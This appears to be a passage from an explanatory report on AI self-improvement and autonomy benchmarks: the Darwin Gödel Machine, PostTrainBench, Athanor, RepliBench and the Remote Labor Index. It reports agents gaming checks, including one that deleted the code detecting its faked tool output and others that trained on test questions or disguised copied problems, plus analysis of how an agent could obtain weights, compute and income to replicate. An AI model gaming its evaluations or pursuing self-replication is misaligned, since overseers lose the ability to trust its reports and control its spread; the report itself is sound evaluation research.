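The system's score could rise without the system getting better at improving itself. To check, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every change, and it still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. So 19 points of the 30-point gain required no recursion, only an unchanging agent making many attempts and a test to choose among them.

The remaining 11 points are evidence that better agents also made better changes. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made all the changes. The comparison is imperfect because the full run cost about twice as much and the team appears to have run each version only once on SWE-bench. But the simpler version's progress slowed early, so spending more on it might not have helped much.

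The archive mattered even more. A version that always modified its latest working agent reached only 23.0%, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. A version that always modified its highest-scoring agent reached 39.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the finished agents kept their advantage with other models and on the other benchmark.

| Where the agent evolved | What they tested it on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
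|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini in the tests | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini in the tests | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
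| Polyglot, with o3-mini in the tests | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also worked well with other models, and it helped a newer model more than the one it evolved with. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point when it switched models. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot result is weak support. On Polyglot, switching the original agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than the whole evolutionary run achieved.

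Zhang and colleagues tested whole agents, so the results do not show which changes carried over. A better editing tool probably helps most models, while a fix for one model's habits may not help another. They acknowledge that newer models can manage with simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but expect features such as external memory to remain useful on harder work.

### The need for an automatic test

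Both systems need an automatic way to check whether a change was an improvement. SEAL used a set of questions and answers for each passage, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used programming tasks with tests that the new code had to pass. Most web pages come with neither, so a system could fine-tune itself on them but could not use these methods to check whether that had helped.

A useless change can pass a bad test. Suppose a program is supposed to sort a list of numbers, and the test checks only that its output is in order. A change that makes the program always return an empty list will pass. If the system keeps whatever passes, it will keep that change and build on it.

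Something similar happened to Zhang and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without having used the tool, and they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. The scaffold added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool, and the test counted any markers in the model's own text as faking.

One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes, but it had not stopped faking. Against instructions, it had removed the code that added the markers, so the test could no longer detect the faking. Selecting by score alone would have favored this agent over another that made real progress and scored 1.67. The team had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

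Luck is enough to fool a test with too few tasks. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks on average, and 80 changes to it make no difference at all. If each altered version attempts 10 tasks, the chance that at least one solves five or more is

1 − 0.967⁸⁰ ≈ 93%

Luck cannot explain the best version's main SWE-bench gain, from 20% to 50%, because the chance of such a result from luck alone on 200 tasks is practically zero. Luck may have inflated the Polyglot gain, though. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

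On SWE-bench, the prompt that asked o1 for improvements included the hidden tests for the failed task, so the system could in principle have written the answers into its code. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they read the logs and code changes, and the gains with other models are also evidence against it.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while the page is still in its context. That would let SEAL train on ordinary text, but a model that misunderstands a page would probably write questions that reward the misunderstanding. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that agents inspect the code of several modified versions and combine the parts that fit together, without using task scores to decide what to keep. That would avoid the testing, but the result would depend on how well the agent can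 judge code by reading it.

### Whether models need to learn on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks these weaknesses are a major obstacle to AI progress. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he calls it a "huge huge problem" that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing what they learned before. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. They were fairly good from the start, but unlike his human editors, they did not improve with practice.

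Patel compares the way people have to teach current models to a saxophone class in which each student makes one attempt and is sent away, and the next student gets written advice. However good the advice became, no student could play well from it. He doubts that summaries can preserve what a model picks up about his preferences during a session, and he has seen Claude Code undo a hard-won improvement because the summary omitted the reason for it.

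Patel's critics mostly accept that a model's weights do not change during use, but they think this matters less than he claims. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that continual learning as Patel describes it does not affect the path of AI progress. He expects that larger systems with more context will eventually appear to learn as people do. Transformer reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks models could transform the world even if they never gained the ability to learn continually.

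Notes seem to work when the lesson is a fact, a procedure or a piece of code. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, for example, is a large collection of saved code. Patel makes an exception for software engineering because so much of it is text. His case is stronger for tacit knowledge, such as an editor's sense of what an audience likes.

Longer contexts may not solve this either. In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, its author argues that a model can use its context only to choose among ideas it can already represent, so a truly new idea could be out of reach however much text the model is given. Frequent retraining would avoid that limit, but another commenter notes that starting from scratch is increasingly expensive, while repeatedly updating the same model risks catastrophic forgetting. Developers can take a middle course by continuing to train an existing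 model on a mixture of old and new text. That gives the model new knowledge every few weeks or months, which is much slower than a person learns on the job.

If somebody solves the problem, this part of the internet scenario becomes much more plausible. Patel points out that copies of one AI could work in many different jobs and pool what they learned, which might quickly amount to superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. But the pooling could be difficult. SEAL's accuracy was lower when the model learned 200 passages together than when it learned them one at a time, and Zweiger and colleagues think this was probably because the updates interfered with one another.

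Patel expects continual learning to be solved gradually. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. In December, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he predicted that companies would soon release partial versions, that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and that the first company to make progress would not see runaway gains. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds that AI companies are paying to train models in specific skills such as using Excel, which would make little sense if a human-like learner were close.

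Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic. According to Transformer, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also suggests that methods for learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. But in May 2026 *What are the real problems of continual learning?* still described a growing sense that continual learning was one of the largest gaps between people and AI.

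Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, was among the most discussed technical attempts at continual learning going into 2026. It gives a model some weights that change quickly in response to new information and others that change slowly and preserve older knowledge. A model built this way, HOPE, did better than standard designs on several benchmarks, but the largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks did not test whether it could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, a specialist in continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

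Developers also have safety reasons to leave the weights fixed after release. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps learning. If a model learned from every conversation, users could deliberately teach it harmful behaviour, which would be easier than planting documents in its original training data.

### Later self-modifying agents

Several research groups have since built on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which was designed on the assumption that an agent that codes well will also be good at improving itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of the later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine drops that assumption and guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task, which avoids a separate two-week search.

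Zhang's team did not let its agents change the rules for choosing parents or managing the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the procedure that modifies the agents editable too, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains in more than one field. In principle, this brings such systems closer to recursive self-improvement, because a better procedure could find the next improvement sooner.

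It is not clear that any of the 2026 systems has produced gains that keep compounding. Researchers would have to show that later agents find improvements of the same size with less effort than earlier ones, or larger improvements with the same effort. A higher final score is not enough, since the unchanging agent in Zhang's experiment also produced one. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examines the evidence behind claims of compounding gains.

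In the 2025 results, SEAL's gains mostly levelled off after one or two rounds, while the Darwin Gödel Machine was still improving late in its run. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. Their best agent scored below the leading commercial agents of the time.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* notes that recent systems of this kind still leave the language model unchanged. If Ord is right that redesigning a scaffold around a fixed model soon stops producing improvements, these systems' gains should level off. Zhang and colleagues suggest having the agent rewrite the script that trains its model, but did not try it because training a model takes so much computing power. Each round would then take longer, because it would include a training run as well as a test.

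## Training another model from public data: PostTrainBench and Athanor

In 2026, several research groups gave agents enough computing power to post-train small open models using data, software and published methods that are free on the web. This tests whether an agent that knows a lot about a skilled job can do it.

### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model (pretrained but not post-trained), one H100 chip, ten hours and open access to the internet. The agent had to raise the model's score on one named test. It started without training data or code, and nobody answered questions along the way. It was not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or start from a different model.

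The benchmark uses four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Its seven tests cover school and competition mathematics, science, programming, function calling, medical advice and creative writing. A full evaluation therefore takes 28 runs and produces 28 specialised models. These were the average scores in March 2026:

| Models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, untouched | 7.5% |
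| Base models, shown a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The makers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

The average gives more weight to tests on which the makers gained less from their own post-training:

weight of a test ∝ 1 ÷ (makers' score − base score)

Competition mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as function calling.

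Base models score so badly partly because they answer in the wrong format. On four-option science questions they average 8.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding a few examples to the prompt fixes much of this without any training and raises their overall average from 7.5% to 18.1%, which makes the higher figure a more useful baseline. Opus 4.6 beat that baseline by about five points, and its whole lead came from function calling. The other six tests, using the benchmark's weights, contribute 17.5 points to Opus 4.6's average and 18.0 points to the average of the untrained models with examples.

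In one run, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, lost hours to a training job that was too large to finish in time. It was training Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, to write short Python programs. It searched the web for a dataset, wrote a filter to keep test questions out, and began training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, the command timed out with training 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file, which brought Gemma's score from zero to 28.7%. It then trained again on 30,000 examples and raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, plus up to $30 for the chip. A short timing test at the start would have saved more than half of the ten hours allowed.

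Agents were improving quickly, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about five months before Opus 4.6, scored 9.9%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Matching the models' makers would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one).

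### The exception on function calling

Function calling means turning a request into a correctly written command for another program. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, for example, the model has to output the name of the right function with exactly the right arguments. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling test, while Google's own version scored 67%. An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, while the version from its maker, Hugging Face, scored 84%.

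In these comparisons, the agent had to improve a single score, whereas Google had to produce one model that could chat, reason and write code. The test also suits a short training run because much of it depends on exact formatting. The base models average only 1.5% on it.

The 89% score also calls for some caution. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on this test's questions, apparently because the public dataset labels them as training data. Over 12 runs, it did so with three of the four base models. Another language model inspected the runs, and any run it flagged received the base model's score, so the run that scored 89% presumably passed. But Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the inspector may miss violations.

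### How the agents cheated

In a later audit, the inspecting model flagged 23 cases involving five agents. Most had trained on test questions, either by loading them directly or by copying them into examples described as synthetic. One agent, whose own training kept failing, submitted the developer's finished model instead. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed the functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, so high scores did not require cheating.

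Some violations may come from forgetting. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of its context window.

Without the outside inspector, these inflated scores would have counted as real gains, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's test for faking.

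### Athanor's four agents

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led from ByteDance and Duke University, gave agents a harder task and far more computing power. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 worked as a team for 104 hours, each with eight data-centre chips. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had to produce a single model that was good at six things. They could use public datasets, problems they generated, and answers written by models they had trained themselves, but they could not call or download any other model.

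The agents could see their scores on one set of tests. A second set measured the same six skills with different questions, and the agents did not know it existed. The model rose from 15.9 to 67.3 on the visible tests and from 9.2 to 48.2 on the hidden ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which the researchers used as their main comparison, scored 66.5 and 47.9. The hidden tests break down as follows:

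| Skill | Base model | Athanor's model | Alibaba's instruct release | Alibaba's reasoning release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Programming | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Acting over many steps | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
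| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

The two middle averages are too close to tell apart. The agents' model did better on four skills but clearly worse on mathematics and logic, and the release that Alibaba trained for long reasoning was well ahead of both. Still, the hidden test results are good evidence that the agents improved the model's general abilities and did not just fit it to the questions they could see. The main weakness is that the team ran only one campaign, so nobody knows how much the result would vary if they repeated it.

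### The recipe, stage by stage

The scores in this list are from the visible tests, with the shorter answer limits used during the campaign. Under those limits, the base model scored 16.1 and the final model scored 66.1.

1. **Fine-tuning on examples.** Each agent assembled roughly 300,000 to 600,000 examples covering all six skills and trained the base model on them once. The best of the resulting models that fed into the final one scored 49.7.
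2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote several answers to each problem and a program marked them right or wrong. Training then made the answers that did better than the others more likely. This raised the best score to 61.7.
3. **Merging.** The agents averaged the weights of models that different agents had trained, then moved the result further away from the base model. This brought the score to 65.5.
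4. **Self-distillation.** The merged model wrote four answers to each problem. The agents kept the shortest correct one and fine-tuned the model on those answers. After further rounds and more averaging, the score was 66.1.

The second stage worked only after one agent diagnosed why the fine-tuned model often repeated itself until it ran out of space. This happened when the model always chose the most probable next token, as it did in the evaluator's runs on five of the six tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not fix the problem because it used answers whose tokens were chosen partly at random, and such answers rarely loop. The agent rewrote the training program so that about a quarter of the answers used the most probable tokens. On a small validation set, the number of loops fell from 86 to 18. With a rebuilt set of problems as well, the agent's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The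 other three agents were using the new training program within six hours.

The third stage relies on simple arithmetic:

new weight = base weight + f × (merged weight − base weight)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the merged one, setting f to 1.2 gives 0.62. If training moved the weights in a useful direction, moving them a little further may help. In one case this raised the score from 63.3 to 64.0, though logic improved while knowledge got worse. The method needs no further training, so an agent can try it with little compute and keep the result if the score rises.

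Zhou and colleagues describe the whole recipe as a recombination of known methods. Their starter code already included programs for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging, and running it unchanged gave a score of 36.4. The agents chose the data, the order of the stages and the mixtures of weights, and wrote the self-distillation programs and the fix for the loops.

### What the campaign cost

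The chips are the main expense, and their cost is easy to check:

4 agents × 8 chips × 104 hours = 3,328 chip-hours

3,328 × $3.49 an hour = $11,615

Running the agents cost $1,074, bringing the total to about $12,700. The researchers report about $11,800 because they charge only for the 3,086 chip-hours in which a job held a chip. Their rounded figure of $12,000 is therefore reasonable for the campaign. That figure excludes the cost of pretraining the base model, creating the public datasets and building Athanor. A training run for a frontier model would cost far more.

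The early gains were much cheaper than the later ones. The best score reached about 50 after $1,100 of spending and about 60 after $2,400. The last six points cost about $8,000.

### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

The March result of 23.2 and the October result of 67.3 come from experiments that differ in almost every respect, so the increase is not a reliable measure of how much AI agents improved over those seven months.

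| | PostTrainBench | Athanor |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents produced | 28 models, each for one test | One model for six skills |
| Base models | Four, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters | One, with 4 billion |
| Computing | 10 chip-hours per model | 3,328 chip-hours |
| Best or only trainer | One Claude Opus 4.6 agent per run | Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents |
| Help provided | Standard software and a scoring program | Starter code, managed jobs and screened data |
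| Average | Weighted | Plain |

PostTrainBench and Athanor also use different tests. The agents closed 36% of the gap to the makers' versions on PostTrainBench and 101% on Athanor's hidden tests, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the makers' versions differ. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, PostTrainBench uses Alibaba's original release, which writes out its reasoning before answering. That release scores 73.3 and 50.6 on Athanor's tests, higher than the version the agents matched.

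Athanor therefore shows that a team of recent agents can do this job with a generous budget and good tools, but not how much of the improvement came from better agents. Running Opus 5.5 under the original ten-hour rules would be a cleaner test of that.

### Distillation through public datasets

Athanor's agents could not ask a stronger model for help, but they trained on solutions that one had generated. Within the first hour, all four chose the same main source, a public collection of these long worked solutions called AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled. It supplied 76% to 87% of the public examples in each agent's first training set. Alibaba built its small Qwen3 models in a similar way, by distilling its own larger ones.

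The first stage of the recipe, which used this collection, accounts for 33.6 of the 50 points the model gained during the campaign. This figure only roughly measures how much distillation contributed, because fine-tuning also taught the model how to format its answers, and the later stages built on the first. The reinforcement learning stage added another 12 points and needed problems with checkable answers, but not solutions from a stronger model.

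For a weak model, such datasets are a small version of Bostrom's content overhang. Somebody else has already paid to run the stronger model and published the results, so an agent can use them within hours. A model that is among the best has much less to gain, because nobody can publish solutions from a better one. Fast progress up to the level of existing models is therefore weak evidence that agents could go beyond that level as quickly.

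### One recipe and slow experiments

Athanor's agents searched a narrow range of ideas. Of the 447 datasets the researchers supplied, they looked at 43 and used 27. No agent ran a controlled comparison between the main collection and an alternative. At hour 36, one agent noticed that every model the team had trained depended on that collection, and it trained a new model on other data. Its score stayed near 55 while the team's best was near 62, so the agent dropped it. A second alternative also fell short. The comparison favoured the main line of models, which already combined several agents' work.

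Copies of one model tend to start from the same ideas, so adding copies increases the number of experiments more than the range of ideas they test. The best score reached 60 within the first day and rose by only about seven points over the next three days. In the last two days, the models that led to the final one used no new source of training data.

The agents also rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct, though they did catch solutions that were too long, puzzles that were too easy and 1,093 examples that the marking program could not score. One agent noted that some of the supposedly correct answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

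Even if the agents had thought a thousand times faster, they would have finished the same experiments hardly any sooner. They spent 87% of their time waiting for results, while the chips were idle and waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time. A typical reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours, a full evaluation took 26 minutes, and each agent's first fine-tuning run took between 4.4 and 8.5 hours. To speed up substantially, the agents would have needed more chips or better choices of what to try.

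### Gains in one field, losses in others

An average score can hide a loss in one field behind a gain in another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PARETORSI-GYM*, looked for such losses by asking agents to improve a model in five fields at once. Over five rounds, each agent chose training data from a public website, set a few training details, and saw the model's scores on one set of tests. The researchers used hidden tests for the final results.

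Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average gain of 2.3 points across three base models. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points and DeepSeek's V4 Flash lost 0.3. The largest changes were on Ministral-3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The last column below shows the results when an agent found the datasets and a person decided which examples to use.

| Field | Before training | Opus 5 choosing | A person choosing |
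|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.9 | 34.6 | 65.7 |
| Science | 27.7 | 29.0 | 19.7 |
| Medicine | 23.7 | 38.5 | 39.7 |
| Finance | 17.6 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| Programming | 26.7 | 39.3 | 50.5 |

Part of the gain in medicine came from teaching the model to end its answer with an option letter, which it had often failed to do. The researchers traced the problem with mathematics in a run on another model, whose score fell by 20.1 points in the first round. The budget limited the number of tokens, so the agent had picked short solutions to fit in more examples. But that model did better at mathematics when it wrote out long reasoning, and training on short examples taught it not to. The agent corrected this in the second round and recovered the lost score with a seventh as many examples.

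Such corrections did not always last. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the round with the best visible scores was not the final one. The agents also chose examples with little inspection. In 49 of the 50 rounds with available logs, the agent saw short previews but did not open a single example in full.

Wang and colleagues conclude that human supervision is still crucial. Their results clearly support this for Ministral, where the person's choices beat the agent's by about seven points on average, almost entirely because of mathematics. On the other two base models, the averages differ by less than a point. The person's choices also lowered Ministral's science score by eight points, so human choices, like the agents', can improve one field at the expense of another. Some trade-offs are hard to avoid because the five fields share one set of weights and one data budget.

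### How much the tools matter

An agent's scaffold and other tools can change its results as much as switching to a better model. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents on PostTrainBench tools and written procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. For example, the agent must inspect the scoring program before choosing a data format and try a small training run before a large one.

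| Agent model and scaffold | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1% | 19.6% |

In OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, the tools raised DeepSeek's model almost to the level of GPT-5.4 without the tools. The researchers used a different chip from the original benchmark, so comparisons within their study are more reliable than comparisons with the benchmark's leaderboard. Rank and colleagues found that changing the scaffold had an even larger effect on one model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in OpenCode, though Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in OpenCode and in Anthropic's scaffold.

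AutoTrainess tells agents how to work. Earlier versions of Athanor did too, with a fixed form for each recipe and required approval for each experiment, but in its designers' experience these rules held stronger agents back more than they helped. The designers kept the tools for running jobs and left the research decisions to the agents. Procedures that help a weaker agent may therefore get in the way of a stronger one, while reliable tools for running and scoring experiments seem useful to both.

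Besides writing software for Athanor, people studied earlier campaigns to find what was slowing the agents down, and during this one they moved agents to new machines when the hosting platform took theirs back. At about hour 16, they also told the agents that only the team's best model would count, a rule missing from the original instructions. Until then, the agents had read one another's files but shared no notes or models. The first agent to fetch a teammate's model did so 56 seconds after the message. From hour 21 on, every new best model combined the work of several agents.

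### Whether the trained model could become the trainer

The agents that trained Athanor's model were far more capable than it was, and their own weights did not change during the campaign. For recursive self-improvement, the model would have to take over the training, and it almost certainly could not. Yu and colleagues tried smaller models as the training agent, including one with 35 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as Athanor's, and found that they performed poorly. On PostTrainBench, several much larger models, including Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2 Thinking, did no better on average than leaving the base models untouched.

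To train a successor at least as capable as themselves, the agents would need a strong enough base model, far more computing power than four servers provide, and training data that goes beyond what existing models have written. Agents doing research on frontier models inside an AI company could already have the first two.

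## Getting money and computers: RepliBench and the Remote Labor Index

To keep running outside its developer's systems, an agent needs a copy of some model's weights, computers to run them on and a way to pay for those computers. Training a more capable successor would take far more computers and money. RepliBench tests whether agents can obtain computers and copy themselves onto them, and the Remote Labor Index tests whether they can do work that people pay for.

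### The four parts of RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench in April 2025. RepliBench divides self-replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers, into four areas and tests them with 20 evaluations. The tasks are simplified versions of real actions, such as buying time on a cloud provider's computers and passing a know-your-customer check, which financial services use to verify identity.

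At launch the Institute tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. These scores gave the model ten attempts at each task and counted a single success as enough. If a model succeeds on only 7% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten works is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

Ten attempts are realistic when an agent can rerun a program until it works, but much less so for an identity check, where the provider may close the account after one failure.

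The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best scores in each area, from the third quarter of 2025, were:

| Area | Best score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining a model's weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computers | 84% |
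| Copying itself onto them | 46% |
| Staying on them | 70% |

An agent that wants to replicate has to do all four. If the scores were the chances of success at each stage, and the stages were independent, the chance of getting through them all would be

0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 22%

The true figure could be higher, because an agent can sometimes retry a failed step, or lower, because real steps are harder than the simplified ones and the agent has to stay undetected throughout. The four scores also may not all belong to the same model. The AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and in December 2025 it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

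Those scores are more than a year old and predate all the current leading models, so they probably understate what agents can do. In 2026, agents also gained access without permission outside replication tests. For example, OpenAI's internal agents went online and attacked the company Hugging Face, as Franzen (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*.

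The first area, obtaining weights, may matter less than its place in the benchmark suggests. An agent that can't obtain its own weights could download and run an open model instead, without stealing anything. The Institute cites outside estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind closed ones, so the replacement would be somewhat weaker than the original.

### Real freelance jobs

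An agent could also try to earn money for computing through lawful work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and about $633, because some projects were very large.

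The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people compare the result with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so Manus had mostly succeeded on cheap jobs. Reviewers found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36%. For example, an agent might submit an eight-second video when the project required eight minutes.

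Scores have since risen very quickly. The July figure below comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that run the benchmark. The November figure comes from a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

| Date | Best agent or model | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
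| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center says that the best score doubles every three months. This fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, which is about four doublings in a little over twelve months. The score can double only once more, to about 83%, because it can't exceed 100%. The top model is also well ahead of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 came second in November with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%.

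Some of the rise may come from a better setup. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describes a limit of $30 of computing per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its work. An agent on its own could use the same setup if it could pay for it, so the change in setup is less of a problem for judging whether an agent could earn money than for comparing models.

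The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at jobs that had taken people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some artwork and programming that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which can be quick for a skilled professional.

Agents are worse than people at recognising acceptable work. The Center built an automated judge from a frontier model and set its threshold so that it agreed with people on earlier models' work. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its actual 3D model. To catch this, the judge would have had to open the 3D file. An agent working alone has the same difficulty judging its own output, and would often find out that a job was bad only when the client refused to pay.

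### From finished projects to an income

The index doesn't test whether an AI can find a client, agree on a price or answer questions halfway through a job. The 358 freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had completed 89 earlier jobs on average. That sort of record persuades clients to hire someone, and a new account doesn't have one.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a broader objection. They expect scores on the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks to rise as AI becomes more useful, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession. Later evidence supports them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard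 it expects of an employee.

An agent doesn't need to replace an employee in order to make money, though. It needs to earn more from the jobs that succeed than it spends on all the jobs it attempts:

cost per accepted project = spending per attempt ÷ share accepted

At the limit of $150 an attempt, Fable 5's 15.8% acceptance rate works out to a cost of $949 per accepted project, well above the average price of $633. If Fable 5.2 had the same limit, the cost at its 41.3% acceptance rate would be $363, below the average price but above the median of $200. Actual spending was presumably below the limit, and an agent could improve its chances by taking only the kinds of job it does well, such as logos, sound effects and reports.

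The bigger problem with this business is competition. If Fable 5.2 can make a logo that a client would accept, the client can ask Fable 5.2 for one directly, and thousands of other sellers can use it to sell logos too. Prices for such work should then fall towards the cost of running the model. An agent might still earn enough to keep running before prices fall, or find work that its clients don't realise a model can do, but the 2025 prices in the index are a poor guide to what it could charge.

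### What a large training run costs

Keeping a model running is one expense. Training a better one is much larger, and simple arithmetic gives its approximate size. Suppose the agent wants to train a model on 100 trillion tokens, about three times DeepSeek's published figure for V4-Pro. The model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, and the active ones determine the amount of arithmetic.) At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes

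6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An H100 can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in training, which is some 40% of its theoretical maximum. With 10,000 of them:

6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 174 days

At $2.50 per chip per hour, the cluster costs $25,000 an hour and the whole run about $104 million. Ten times as many chips would finish in 17 days for the same price. On the 32 chips that Athanor's agents used, the run would take 149 years.

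The total covers one run that works the first time. It leaves out failed runs, the smaller experiments needed to decide what to train, and any data the agent has to buy. A smaller run would cost proportionally less, and newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, so $104 million is only a rough guide.

Freelance work would not pay for this soon. At the average price in the Remote Labor Index, the agent would need about 165,000 accepted projects, more than 700 times the number in the index. The freelancers in the study had each earned a total of $23,364 on Upwork, on average, which would rent the cluster for 56 minutes.

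A modest income is enough to pay for smaller improvements. Athanor's campaign cost $12,000, the price of 19 average projects, though it improved a small model rather than the agents that ran it.

### Copies are much cheaper

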